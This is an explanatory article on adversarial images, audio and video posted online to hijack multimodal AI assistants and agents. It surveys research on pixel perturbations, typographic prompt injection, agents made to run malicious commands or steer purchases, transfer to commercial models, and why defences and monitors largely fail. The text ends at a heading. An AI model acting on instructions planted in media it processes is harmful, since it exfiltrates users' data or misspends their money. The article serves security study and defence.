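# Adversarial images, audio and video posted online as a lasting danger to AI assistants

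## What is adversarial media, and how does it reach an assistant?

Adversarial media are images, audio recordings and videos that someone has deliberately altered to make an AI model misread them or act against its user. The alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. Researchers first studied adversarial images as a weakness of programs that sort images into categories. The subject has grown with multimodal assistants, which answer users' requests and take in images, audio or video as well as text, because much of what they now process comes from strangers.

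*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case. Someone posts an ordinary-looking picture on social media. Later, a user with no connection to the poster gives a routine job to an agent, an assistant that can also act, for example by clicking, typing or running commands. The agent takes screenshots to navigate the computer, and one happens to include the post, though the user never opened the picture or asked about it. Small changes in the picture's pixels cause the agent's model to write a short program instead of the next step of the job. The agent's software runs the program, which sends the user's private data to the poster.

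### From file to action

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three whole numbers between 0 and 255 that give the brightness of its red, green and blue. When a user uploads a picture to a chatbot, those numbers go to the model fairly directly. An agent instead captures the whole screen, so an attacker's picture arrives as one patch among menus, icons and other people's posts, and the attacker doesn't control the rest. In the agents that Aichberger and colleagues describe, a program called a screen parser then draws numbered boxes around the clickable items and lists them for the model.

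Large pictures usually shrink at this point. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, gives the example of a 3840 × 2160 pixel picture, the size of a 4K screen, which shrinks to 2576 × 1449 on recent models and to 1456 × 819 on older ones. OpenAI leaves more of the choice to the developer. GPT-6 Astra takes a 2048 × 2048 picture at full size by default and reduces it to 1600 × 1600 at the "high" setting. Resizing recalculates the pixels, so an attacker who wants a computed pattern to reach the model has to allow for it.

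The model works on the picture in small squares, 28 pixels on a side for Claude and 32 for GPT-6 Astra. A component called the vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers of the sort that the language model uses for words. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, write the arrangement in two open assistants, LLaVA and PandaGPT, roughly like this:

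reply = D( E(question) ‖ V(picture) )

V is the vision encoder, E encodes the user's words, the double bar joins the two results into one sequence, and D is the part of the language model that writes the reply, a piece of a word at a time. The encoded picture therefore sits beside the user's words and can influence every part of the reply. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI passes the model a file's metadata, the hidden notes that can record who made the file and how, so a warning that a website wrote into the metadata would have no effect on the model.

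A chatbot's reply ends up as text on a screen, but an agent's software scans the reply for commands in a fixed format and carries them out, so a line of text becomes a keystroke or a sent email. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) pointed out early, in *Image Hijacks*, that untrusted material that controls an assistant's text therefore also controls its actions. The fixed format gives some accidental protection, since a command with one misspelt name may fail to run.

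### How small is a small change?

A perturbation is a small computed change to the pixels of a picture or the samples of a recording. A program calculates whether to raise or lower each value to make the attacker's preferred result more likely. Random noise of the same strength does little to most models.

The perturbation budget is the most that any colour value in a pixel may change, written as a fraction of the full brightness range. Under a budget of 8/255, a pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200 may end up with red from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. Each colour can move by about 3% of the range in either direction, which leaves 17 possible values per colour and 4,913 possible colours for the pixel. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, then |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8 for every colour value i.

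The budget limits how much the attacker can change each number in an image, but not how many numbers they can change. A picture of 1000 × 1000 pixels holds three million numbers, and the attacker can change all of them together, so even a tight limit leaves many options. Bailey and colleagues tested an attack meant to make LLaVA answer any question with one exact sentence. It worked in 99% of trials with a budget of 8/255, in 94% at 4/255 and in none at 2/255.

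Some attackers can alter only part of what the model receives, so for them it makes more sense to limit the area they can change. In the same experiments, a square of 60 × 60 pixels, covering 7% of the picture, achieved a 95% success rate when it could hold any colours and stayed in a fixed place. When its position varied at random, the square had to cover about half the picture to reach the same rate, and in both cases the alteration would be visible.

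### Three kinds of attack

In a misperception attack, the perturbation makes the model mistake one picture for another, and the model then describes the picture it seems to have received. For example, a person sees an ordinary photograph of one politician, and the assistant discusses a different one. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues stress in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that the model follows its training throughout, giving a helpful and honest answer about the wrong picture. Training a model to refuse bad requests therefore does nothing against this attack. The attack is also limited, because the attacker can get only what an honest answer about the other picture would contain.

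An output-forcing attack has no such limit. The attacker computes the perturbation so that the model produces an exact string, such as a command, whatever the picture shows. Bailey and colleagues made LLaVA recommend a download from a malicious website and, in another test, write a command to email the user's words to the attacker. A person looking at the picture sees at most some faint noise. The malicious image patches in the social media case are output-forcing attacks.

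In the written-instruction attack, the attacker puts words into the picture, plainly or faintly, and the model reads and follows them. This needs no computed noise. It is a form of prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into material that a model was only supposed to process. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) calls it "typographic prompt injection" and points out that the words can get past safety filters that check only text. Anyone who looks closely can read the words, though there may be very few of them. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) adds a single line of small text at the top of the image.

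In all three, the user is the victim, unlike in jailbreaks, where users themselves supply a doctored picture to get a model past its rules.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

Any claim that an attack works depends on a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Knowledge makes the largest difference. A white-box attacker can inspect the target model's weights, the numbers set in training, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the replies. Commercial assistants are black boxes to outsiders, but anyone can download an open model and study it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) explains that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system fares against the worst possible adversary. A high white-box success rate is therefore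 stronger evidence of a weakness than of a practical threat.

An attacker can make the file using a model that is open to inspection and rely on it to work on another model that is not, which is called transfer. Zhang and colleagues attack commercial assistants this way, using public vision encoders to make the files. They report that perturbations that change what a model recognises transfer consistently, while those meant to make it obey the attacker transfer unreliably.

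The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker achieved the stated goal. Each study sets its own goal, so the rates can't be compared without checking the goals first. Bailey and colleagues counted a forced sentence only if the reply matched it exactly. Their text-only comparison attack scored 13.5% under this rule, but most of the replies contained the sentence followed by stray text, and a looser rule would have counted those as successes. A low rate also matters more for a posted file than for a single message, because many assistants can encounter the file. If a thousand assistants process a picture that works one time in twenty, the attack will succeed about fifty times.

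### How a stranger's file arrives

Users often give adversarial media to the assistant themselves. People on X ask Grok, the platform's built-in assistant, about pictures in other people's posts. Bagdasaryan and colleagues list less public examples: a photograph in a job applicant's CV, a picture in a marketing email, a voice message on WhatsApp. They point out that cutting a chatbot off from the internet does not protect it, because an unsuspecting user will still give it the file.

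A browsing agent processes files that its user did not choose to show it. Web pages and application windows are full of other people's images, and a shopping assistant may compare product photographs that sellers uploaded. Advertisements can reach more agents than most images because, as Aichberger and colleagues note, advertisers can target the groups most likely to use agents. The same researchers also consider PDF documents and desktop wallpapers. A wallpaper downloaded once can appear in any later screenshot that shows the desktop.

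Chat channels are a newer route. Chen and colleagues connected OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, to a public Discord channel and kept its default settings. Another member of the channel posted a picture containing a written instruction. In response, the agent overwrote a file of notes that it relied on for guidance on its tools. The same member later sent a message that used the planted notes to run code on the owner's machine. Deleting the picture after the notes were overwritten would not have repaired them.

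These routes differ in how many assistants one upload can reach. A doctored CV reaches one or two employers, while a popular post, an advertisement or the main photograph of a product that sells well could reach the assistants of thousands of people. These wider routes make a shared danger conceivable.

### Origins, and early doubts

Adversarial examples are older than AI assistants. According to NIST, researchers showed in 2004 that spam filters had them, and in 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute them. One group's paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), showed that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could make an image classifier give wrong labels. The same perturbation could also fool a second network trained on different pictures, which was the first sign of transfer in such networks.

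Thousands of papers followed, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that most work on defences dealt with "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any real security problem. They argued that attackers seldom need an invisible change. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the video to get past an automatic copyright check, and the viewers will not mind. Hiding a voice assistant's command in innocent-sounding audio matters only if someone who might become suspicious is in the room and the device does not confirm the command aloud. Evidence about real attackers partly supports this view. In a case that NIST cites, researchers examined 4,600 images that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, in which the attackers had used cropping, masking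 and blurring rather than computed perturbations.

Two papers brought the idea to assistants in 2023. In one, from July, Bagdasaryan and colleagues blended instructions into images and sounds. An altered recording made PandaGPT give the user a phishing message, and an altered picture made LLaVA talk like a pirate for the rest of the conversation while still answering questions about the picture correctly. The altered picture makes the model state the instruction in its first reply, and the model keeps following it because its earlier replies are part of its input. The paper was a proof of concept that gave sample conversations but no success rates. The researchers did not limit how much they altered the images and sounds, and the user could see the instruction in that first reply. They also tried adding plain text to the picture, but the models of the time did not respond to it.

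In September, Bailey and colleagues introduced the term "image hijack" and measured these attacks systematically. Their images worked on a thousand user requests that had not been used to make them. This matters for images posted online because the poster cannot know what the user will ask. Some goals were much harder than others. With pixel changes limited to 8/255 of the full range, the model wrote the correct command to email the user's words in 73% of trials, but an image meant to make it answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome succeeded on only 5% of the questions. With no limit on the changes, that figure rose to 85%.

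Both papers assumed white-box access, which was the obvious assumption to doubt. Bagdasaryan and colleagues defended it by arguing that developers release strong models openly and that the code of closed ones may leak. But in tests by Bailey and colleagues, the attacks transferred poorly between models. Pictures made with LLaVA had a 0% success rate on another open model, BLIP-2, and pictures made with BLIP-2 had the same rate on LLaVA. A picture made with two models together worked on both, with success rates of 99.8% and 80.6%, but failed on a third. The paper's example of an assistant at risk, one with access to email and purchases, was also hypothetical.

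Such agents have since arrived, which answers only part of the objection. Zhang and colleagues argue that assistants have made invisible changes useful to attackers. Anyone can see the mistake when a classifier calls a panda a gibbon, but a user who gets a confident account of a picture from an assistant has no sign that it is responding to a different one. That seems right for people who read an answer next to the picture, but it is less clear for agents that work unattended. If nobody is watching the screen, an attacker has little reason to hide anything from a human eye, and the point that Gilmer and colleagues made about simpler methods is again a fairly strong one.

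### Four conditions for a lasting danger

Someone who posts an adversarial file does not choose which assistant will process it, or when. To remain dangerous, the file must meet four conditions. It must work on many models, including some that its maker never had access to and some that did not exist when it was posted. It must still work after websites compress it, agents capture it in screenshots, or it is resized for a model. It must stay available, which depends on the host leaving it up or other people copying it. And it must go unnoticed by the people who see it and by any software that checks for such files.

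Meeting one of these conditions can make another harder to meet. When Bailey and colleagues added random noise to their hijacks, those allowed larger changes to the image held up better, and the large visible squares withstood both noise and heavy JPEG compression. An attacker can therefore make a file more durable by making the changes more visible, but someone is then more likely to spot it. Written instructions involve a similar trade-off. Any assistant that can read is a possible target, because the attacker doesn't need to compute a pattern for a particular model, but a person or a text scanner can find the words.

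## Can an image take over an agent that merely sees it?

A posted picture matters only if it can make someone's agent misbehave. Three studies have tested this with pictures that an agent captures while working on something else. The attackers in all three had white-box access to the model, so the results show how agents built on open models fare against a well-informed attacker. The studies defined a takeover differently. In the first, the model had to write out a short program word for word. In the second, the agent had to change something on the computer, and in the third, it had to click on the attacker's product.

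### Programs hidden in wallpapers and posts

Aichberger and colleagues tested their malicious image patches in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft environment in which agents do everyday jobs on a Windows computer, such as setting a timer or exporting a document as a PDF. The agents ran on open models from the Llama 3.2 Vision series. The researchers placed patches in the middle of a desktop wallpaper and in the image of a post on Bluesky, a social network. Each patch covered about a seventh of the screen and changed no colour value by more than 25/255.

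Aichberger and colleagues made patches for two malicious programs. One opened a pornographic website, and the other was meant to overload the computer's memory with junk. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they say that a patch could also make an agent send out private data, but none of their experiments involved data theft. They assume that a patch able to trigger two different programs could trigger others. That is plausible, because the model only has to write out text, whatever the text does. But a program that finds particular files and sends them somewhere might be longer than the two they tried, and they did not test how length affects success.

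The team made each patch with 12 tasks and 12 screens and tested it on 12 other tasks and 12 other screens. They counted an attempt as a success only if the model's output matched the program exactly. When the model's temperature was set to 0, which removes chance from its choice of words, all four patches worked every time on the unseen tasks and screens. At temperature 1, which allows chance, they worked 75% to 90% of the time. Patches made with only one task and one screen often worked on other tasks but never on other screens.

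The researchers then replaced the screen parser with one they had not used to make the patches. The success rate fell to between 40% and 98% at temperature 0, depending on the patch, and to between 24% and 71% at temperature 1.

In another test, the agent started from an empty desktop and had to open Bluesky and summarise the latest posts. Once it reached Bluesky, the researchers inserted a patch into the screenshots. On unseen screens at temperature 0, the patch for the memory program worked 67% of the time and the patch for the website 42%. These rates are well below the 100% of the simpler test, presumably because the model's input now included a record of the agent's earlier steps. This test is the closest in the study to ordinary use, since an agent usually encounters a post partway through a job.

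Another patch targeted three Llama models at once. It worked on all three at least 93% of the time on unseen tasks and screens, even at temperature 1. It never worked on the fourth model in the series, which was the largest model before training in following instructions, even though it worked on the same model after that training. An attacker therefore has to know fairly exactly which model an agent uses.

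Several assumptions made the attacker's job easier. The post with the patch always came first in the feed, and desktop icons never covered the wallpaper patch. The researchers also chose pictures and positions so that the parser drew no boxes over the patch. They scored the text that the model wrote and assumed that the agent's software would run it. The paper also describes an untested idea for future work, a computer worm in which each hijacked agent shares the picture so that other agents capture it. Yarin Gal, one of the researchers, told *Scientific American* how this might happen with a celebrity photograph on Twitter. The magazine's article *The New Frontier of AI Hacking* also reported that there were no known cases of such attacks outside experiments at the time.

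### When the picture moves

The assumption about position mattered a good deal. On a real shopping site or social feed, the same picture appears in different places and beside different content from one visit to the next. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, reproduced this variation in simulated pages from six shopping, social media and music sites. They tested four open models on 1,200 screens per site and counted an attack as successful if the agent gave the exact command to open the attacker's web address.

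Malicious image patches did poorly here, with average success rates ranging from 5.8% on one model to 11.1% on another. The researchers' own method, Chameleon, is meant to keep working when the surroundings change, and it succeeded between 16.6% and 50.1% of the time. In a single live run on a sealed copy of a music site, an agent that should have opened a playlist opened a promotional page instead.

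The comparison probably favors Chameleon somewhat, because Zhang, Li and colleagues rebuilt the older attack and generated the test pages with the same system that made Chameleon's pictures, though with different content. But the gap between 100% and about 10% is too large for that alone to explain, and it suggests that the success rates on Bluesky posts would not hold in a feed where posts move around. This objection applies less to wallpapers, which stay in place, though a window may cover them.

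### From words to effects

An agent can write a malicious command without doing any harm, because the software may not recognise the command or the agent may type it into the wrong window. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how many attacks fail after the agent writes the command. The attack places an altered picture on a web page so that an agent reading the page enters a command in the terminal, the window where a user types commands to the computer.

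The researchers tested every combination of 15 malicious goals, two web pages, four harmless user requests and five open models, running each of the 600 cases once. The goals included copying a private key, changing a settings file, deleting a folder of course notes and stopping a VPN service. They controlled both web pages, which were a GitHub project page and a local copy of CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. For each case they checked whether the model wrote the full command, whether the agent's software accepted the output as the intended action, and whether the computer's state had changed as intended by the end.

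| Model | Wrote the command | Software accepted the action | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

In the main text, Liu and colleagues describe the 84.5% as an offline measure, taken before the picture went onto a live page, but an appendix defines it over the online cases. Their account of the failures fits the offline description, since some models had written the command offline but produced only a stray click when shown the same picture on a web page. The fall from 84.5% to 47.0% therefore probably has two causes. The picture became less effective when it reached the model through a browser, which can crop, compress or slightly shift it, and models also wrote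 commands in a form that the software couldn't use. Aguvis-7B, for example, often produced explanations or broken fragments.

The fall from 47.0% to 20.3% happened after the software had accepted the action. Some agents typed the command while the wrong window was active, carried out the steps in the wrong order or lacked the necessary permissions. UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote the command in all 120 of its cases but never had a real effect, making it the clearest example of why the model's text alone is not reliable evidence.

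Where the attack succeeded, the user might not have noticed. In one case the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file into the attacker's folder and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for. A user who checks only whether the job is finished would see nothing wrong. But the test did not require the file to leave the computer, so an attacker would have needed at least one more step to get hold of it.

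The models also differ widely around the 20.3% average. Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest of the five, accounts for 67 of the 122 real effects. The rate for the other four together is about 11%.

Even these figures are hard to apply to a posted file, for two reasons. First, when the researchers moved the picture to eight nearby places on the page and tried it 12 times in each, the model wrote the command in none of the 96 trials, compared with 11 of 12 in the original place. A different window size or a new banner at the top of the page could cause a shift like that. Second, the researchers tuned the pictures separately for each model. The 20.3% is thus an average over attacks that each had the right model and the right place, and one picture posted for everybody would presumably do worse.

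The harmless requests may have helped the attacker too. All four required the agent to open a terminal and type something, so the attack only had to change what it typed. Liu and colleagues did not test whether an image could get an agent to open a terminal during a task that didn't need one.

### Steering a purchase

The attack with the highest success rate in realistic conditions has a much smaller goal, which is to make an agent choose the attacker's item from a page of similar ones. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack, called WebMirage. It alters the picture in a single listing, such as a product photograph or a babysitter's profile photo, so that the agent clicks on that listing wherever it appears and whatever surrounds it.

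Han and colleagues tested it on 2,250 tasks. Of these, 1,710 were on 13 public websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Care.com, and 540 were in a test shop. They used four agent set-ups and six open models, and limited the change to 16/255. They kept only tasks that the agent could complete without an attack and in which it had chosen a different item, so every successful attack changed the agent's decision. An attack counted as successful only if the browser carried out the click, so the gap between text and action in *AgentHijack* doesn't affect these figures.

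WebMirage succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average. The best earlier method, Chameleon, succeeded in 17.4% after Han and colleagues adapted it to the task of clicking on a listing. They attribute the difference partly to how these agents select items. The agent gives each item on the page a label, such as a letter or number, and the model replies with the label of its choice. The labels change when the page changes. Chameleon always targets the same label, while WebMirage targets whichever label the attacker's item has at the time.

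The 91.9% comes from page arrangements that the researchers had also used to make the pictures, which would normally be a serious weakness. They therefore tested new arrangements, with the picture beside different items or in a different position, and success fell by only 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of site. A stricter test on shopping pages changed both the neighbouring items and the position, and success still averaged 80.0% under the largest changes in position. Rewording each user request in 30 ways reduced success from 94.1% to 89.8%.

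The agents rarely corrected the mistake later. The attack changed the choice made by an agent called SeeAct in 90.0% of tasks, and in 86.9% the agent went on to complete the purchase, booking or choice of provider. Most of the remaining failures came from pop-ups, login pages and pages that did not load.

The attack succeeded less often when the altered picture was small, averaging 62.8% when the picture covered 2% of the screen, compared with 97.4% at 10%. This may be one reason the attack was weakest on Care.com, where the photographs are small. Another may be that people there ask for things a picture can't show, such as experience.

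WebMirage is also less alarming than the word "hijack" suggests. When the attacker's item was on the page but did not fit the request, agents chose it only 1.8% to 3.0% of the time. A dishonest guitar seller could therefore win sales from people who want a guitar, but rarely from people who want a carpet. The seller could still make money this way, and the buyer may never find out, because the agent bought the kind of item requested.

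#### Other models

Han and colleagues also tested the pictures on models they had not used to make them. The attack worked 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on closely related models, such as a later version of the same model or a variant with extra training, and 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models from different families. In those other families, the altered picture still raised the probability the model gave to the attacker's choice, but usually not by enough to change the click.

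The Llama patch, by contrast, failed completely on a closely related model, probably because its goal was different. A model that must reproduce a program exactly has many chances to make a mistake, whereas a label is only a few characters long and the page offers only a handful of them. If so, updates may not make old files harmless, since the success on related models suggests that a listing made for one version of an open model could keep working after the agent's developer moves to the next.

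#### Defences

The researchers tried several defences. Some change every product picture on the page, and others monitor the agent. The middle column of the table gives the share of tasks the agent still got right when there was no attack. It starts at 100% because the researchers left out the tasks the agent could not do.

| Defence | Correct without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 91.9% |
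| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Blurring | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Random noise, 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| WebSentinel, which looks for injected text | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Consistency Check, which compares image captions | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| WebGuard, which rates the risk of an action | 100.0% | 91.9% |

The three monitoring tools hardly helped because this attack gives them little to detect. The picture contains no written instruction for WebSentinel to find, and WebGuard is not designed to flag a shopping agent for clicking on a product.

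Noise reduced the attack's success only at a strength that also made the agent fail at ordinary shopping. By contrast, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that noise of 8/255 cut Chameleon's success on one site from 60.8% to 11.8% with one model, and the main drawback they reported was visibly poorer pictures. How well a simple filter works against one attack is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work against another.

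Han and colleagues designed another defence specifically against WebMirage. It replaces the usual labels with random six-character codes that change at every step, so an attacker cannot design a fixed image around them. On the retail tasks, attack success fell from 93.8% to 11.7%. But the share of tasks that the agents completed correctly without an attack also fell, from 100% to 15.9%, so the models could barely use the codes. It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the codes stopped the attack or broke the agent. Training models to handle such codes might settle the question, but the team has not yet tried it.

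### Open agents and commercial ones

An image that the user never opened or mentioned can change what an agent built on an open model does, and sometimes what happens to the user's files. The evidence is stronger that an image can change a purchase than that it can make the agent run a malicious program. WebMirage still worked when the content around the image changed, when the image moved, and on related models, while the attacks that force the agent to run a program or command mostly needed a specific model and a predictable position on the screen.

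However, none of these experiments used a file posted on an open platform. Han and colleagues visited the real shopping sites but swapped the picture inside their own browser, so that no customer or merchant would come across it. That was responsible, but it meant the picture never went through a site's upload and processing. The agents were research systems, and the models were mostly small. All five in *AgentHijack* had between 4 and 9 billion weights, and the largest in any of the three studies had 90 billion.

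WebMirage does not cover open agents that reply with screen coordinates instead of a label. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) redirected the clicks of two such models to a location they chose in 45% and 63% of trials. However, they altered the whole screenshot, which someone who can only post a picture cannot do.

The three studies provide no direct evidence about commercial assistants, because none of the teams attacked one. Lukas Aichberger told Scientific American that his team needs access to the language model inside the agent to design an attack. The magazine added that closed models "could still be vulnerable", and Alasdair Paren, another member of the team, criticised companies that want "security through obscurity". Paren has a point, since keeping the weights secret does not make a model robust. But secrecy does remove the access these attacks depend on, so an attacker would have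 to develop the attack on an open model and rely on it transferring to the closed one. The closest evidence comes from WebMirage, where attacks transferred between different model families with success rates of 4.5% to 23.8%, but all of those models were open and were given the same kind of labelled page.

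## Does the same image work on models its maker could not inspect?

People who post a picture for AI assistants to find rarely know which models those assistants run on, so one file can threaten many users only if it also works on models it wasn't made for. The experiments on open agents had mixed results. A patch that made three Llama models write out a program never worked on a fourth, but pictures that steered a purchase kept a little of their effect on unrelated models.

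Transfer depends mostly on what the attacker wants from the picture. The two kinds of computed attack have different goals:

- Misperception: make the vision encoder's representation of the picture match that of a chosen target.
- Output-forcing: maximise the probability that the model writes a chosen string.

Attackers can compute adversarial images on public models that stand in for the target. Images made this way to cause a model to misperceive what they show now fool leading commercial models more often than not, but images made to force a particular output almost never work on them.

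### Forcing an output

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran a large early test on more than 40 open models. They made their jailbreak images with an output-forcing method, maximising the probability of a set of harmful answers. Claude 3 Opus then graded how harmful and how useful each reply was, so an image could count as a success without producing any of those answers word for word.

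Every image jailbroke the model used to make it, but none jailbroke any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. An image made with eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

The researchers then tested easier conditions and found some partial exceptions. They took four models with identical parts and starting values that differed only in some of their training data. A picture made with one of them raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made with. The effect wore off when a single model was trained further. After two more passes through the same data, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% the model got with no attack. The only strong result was that attacking eight near-copies of the target together worked almost as well as attacking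 the target itself. Outsiders have no near-copies of a closed commercial model, but open models often have many public variants.

Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that they weren't ruling out transferable attacks, and that computing the pictures differently might have changed their findings. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a jailbreak picture that transferred much better than earlier ones, partly because the computation gave weight to the meaning of the target answer. Its makers attribute the earlier failures to overfitting, meaning that the pictures suited the stand-in model too closely. So image jailbreaks can now transfer. But in a jailbreak the user has already asked for something harmful, and the picture only has to weaken the refusal. A posted file would have to make an unsuspecting user's assistant do something unrelated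 to the request.

#### The claims about agents

An often-quoted success rate of 75% seems to show that the same image can work on models its maker could not inspect. It comes from *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*, in which Wu, Koh and colleagues (2024) wrote 200 tasks for agents on a classifieds site, a forum and a shop, and altered one picture per task by at most 16/256. An agent built on GPT-4V, then a leading commercial model, did what the attacker wanted in 75% of tasks when the goal was to mislead it about what was on the page, and in 57% when the goal was to make it do something unrelated, such as leaving a comment.

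However, this agent also relied on an open model that captioned every picture on the page, and the researchers used white-box access to attack that model. When they showed the same pictures to GPT-4V directly, it described them accurately 95% of the time and never produced the attacker's caption. The agent acted on the false caption even when the picture contradicted it, so the 75% figure shows that a closed model can be misled through an open component, not how often the attack transfers.

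Wu and colleagues also tried a transfer attack, using public vision encoders as stand-ins for the commercial models. It succeeded in 21% of tasks against GPT-4V alone, and in 43% when GPT-4V first wrote its own captions. Against three other commercial models, it succeeded in 12% to 18% of tasks without captions and 26% to 34% with them. All of these tasks tried to make the model misperceive the image, for example by seeing one planter as five. The team reported no transfer results for unrelated actions.

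#### The 0% results

In September 2026 Chen and colleagues, at UC Berkeley and Meta, tested whether such attacks could make newer models produce exact, harmful outputs. In each task a user asked an ordinary question about a scanned document. The altered document had to make the model either call an unrelated tool with exactly the right arguments or reveal a private detail that its instructions told it to protect. They used 100 tasks for each goal and six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

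The transfer attack from 2024 scored 0% on every model for both goals, although the researchers set no limit on how far the picture could change. This was possibly because the attack works only at low resolution, which suits documents badly. Chen and colleagues therefore built a stronger attack that handled larger pictures and maximised the probability of the exact output on several open models at once. It also scored 0% on every model, even larger ones from the same families as those open models. A third method, CoTTA, produced the right tool call in 10% of tasks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but revealed private details in at most 1% of tasks on any model.

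The comparison is not quite fair to the 2024 attack, which its makers designed to change what a model sees. Making a document look like something else does not supply the arguments of a tool call, so the 2024 attack's 0% result doesn't refute the earlier 21% and 43%. The failure of the stronger attack is more informative, because that attack aimed at the exact string.

One reason to doubt these results is that Chen and colleagues were presenting a rival method, which writes instructions in the picture, so they had less incentive to perfect the attacks they compared it with. But the attacks that Bailey and colleagues tested in 2023 and Schaeffer and colleagues tested in 2024 failed in much the same way, and both teams would have welcomed a success. The tests could also have missed a low success rate. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row,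 and a 1% success rate would matter for a file that thousands of assistants encounter. The stronger attack failed in all 1,200 tries across all models and goals, so a general success rate of 1% is unlikely, but a single model could have been that vulnerable without the tests showing it.

### Changing what the model sees

The results for misperception are very different. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues paired 1,000 ordinary pictures with 1,000 target pictures. Using only public models, they altered each ordinary picture by at most 16/255 so that a model would mistake it for its target. Each commercial model then described both the altered picture and the target in no more than 25 words. GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score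 of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

| Company | Earlier models | Models recent in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 67.2%; GPT-5.5: 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 55.7%; GPT-5.6 Terra: 59.6%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 74.4%; Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 78.9%; Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |
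| Average | 75.0% | 66.7% |

The attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average on the five recent closed models, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The average on six open models was 86.3%, so the closed models were only somewhat harder to attack.

Whether an image transfers depends on the attack method. Jia and colleagues ran two older attacks with the same stand-in models and the same perturbation budget, and their success rates averaged 0.1% and 0.6% on the six earlier commercial models. The best older attack averaged 58.9%. Much of the danger therefore comes from recent improvements in method, and a low success rate in an old paper is weak evidence that a model is safe.

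#### Do newer models resist better?

The fall in the average from 75.0% to 66.7% makes the newer models look more resistant than they are. Three of the five newer models came from OpenAI, whose models resisted best in both groups. If each company counts equally, the average falls only from 75.0% to 71.9%.

The change also differed by company. The attack's average success rate on OpenAI's models fell by about ten percentage points. Claude Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 but slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was a little easier to fool than Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's improvement looks larger against the best of the older attacks, whose average success rate on its models fell from about 42% to 29%, but the new attack raised that to 59%. Some newer models resist better, but this evidence suggests that a better attack can undo the gain within a generation. The tests did not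 include GPT-6 Astra.

#### One file, several models

Someone posting an adversarial picture would want it to fool several models. Jia and colleagues report how often the pictures fooled each model, but not what share fooled all five. If every model received the same 1,000 files, as the set-up implies, each picture fooled an average of 3.3 of the five models. At most 55.7% fooled all five, since that was the rate for the most resistant model, and the share could be much lower.

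Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, show one picture that led several commercial models to describe the same false scene. In tests on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, their attack's best success rate was 93%, without querying the target model beforehand.

In judging whether the danger will last, the models' release dates matter as much as the attack's success rates. The public models that Jia and colleagues used as stand-ins are all older than the five recent commercial models, some by years. The altered pictures did not depend on the models they later fooled, so an attacker with the same method could have posted them before those models existed.

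#### Goals in between

Some attackers only need to sway a model's judgment, without making it produce an exact string or a false description. Researchers have begun to use AI models to review scientific papers, and *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) reports that small changes to a paper's figures raised the scores these models gave. Figures altered using one open model also raised the scores given by others, including models three to five times larger. The study covers only open models, but its results fit with the partial transfer of the pictures that steered purchases. Attackers seem to have a better chance of swaying an unfamiliar model's judgment than of making it produce a string in which every character is correct.

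### What the percentages count

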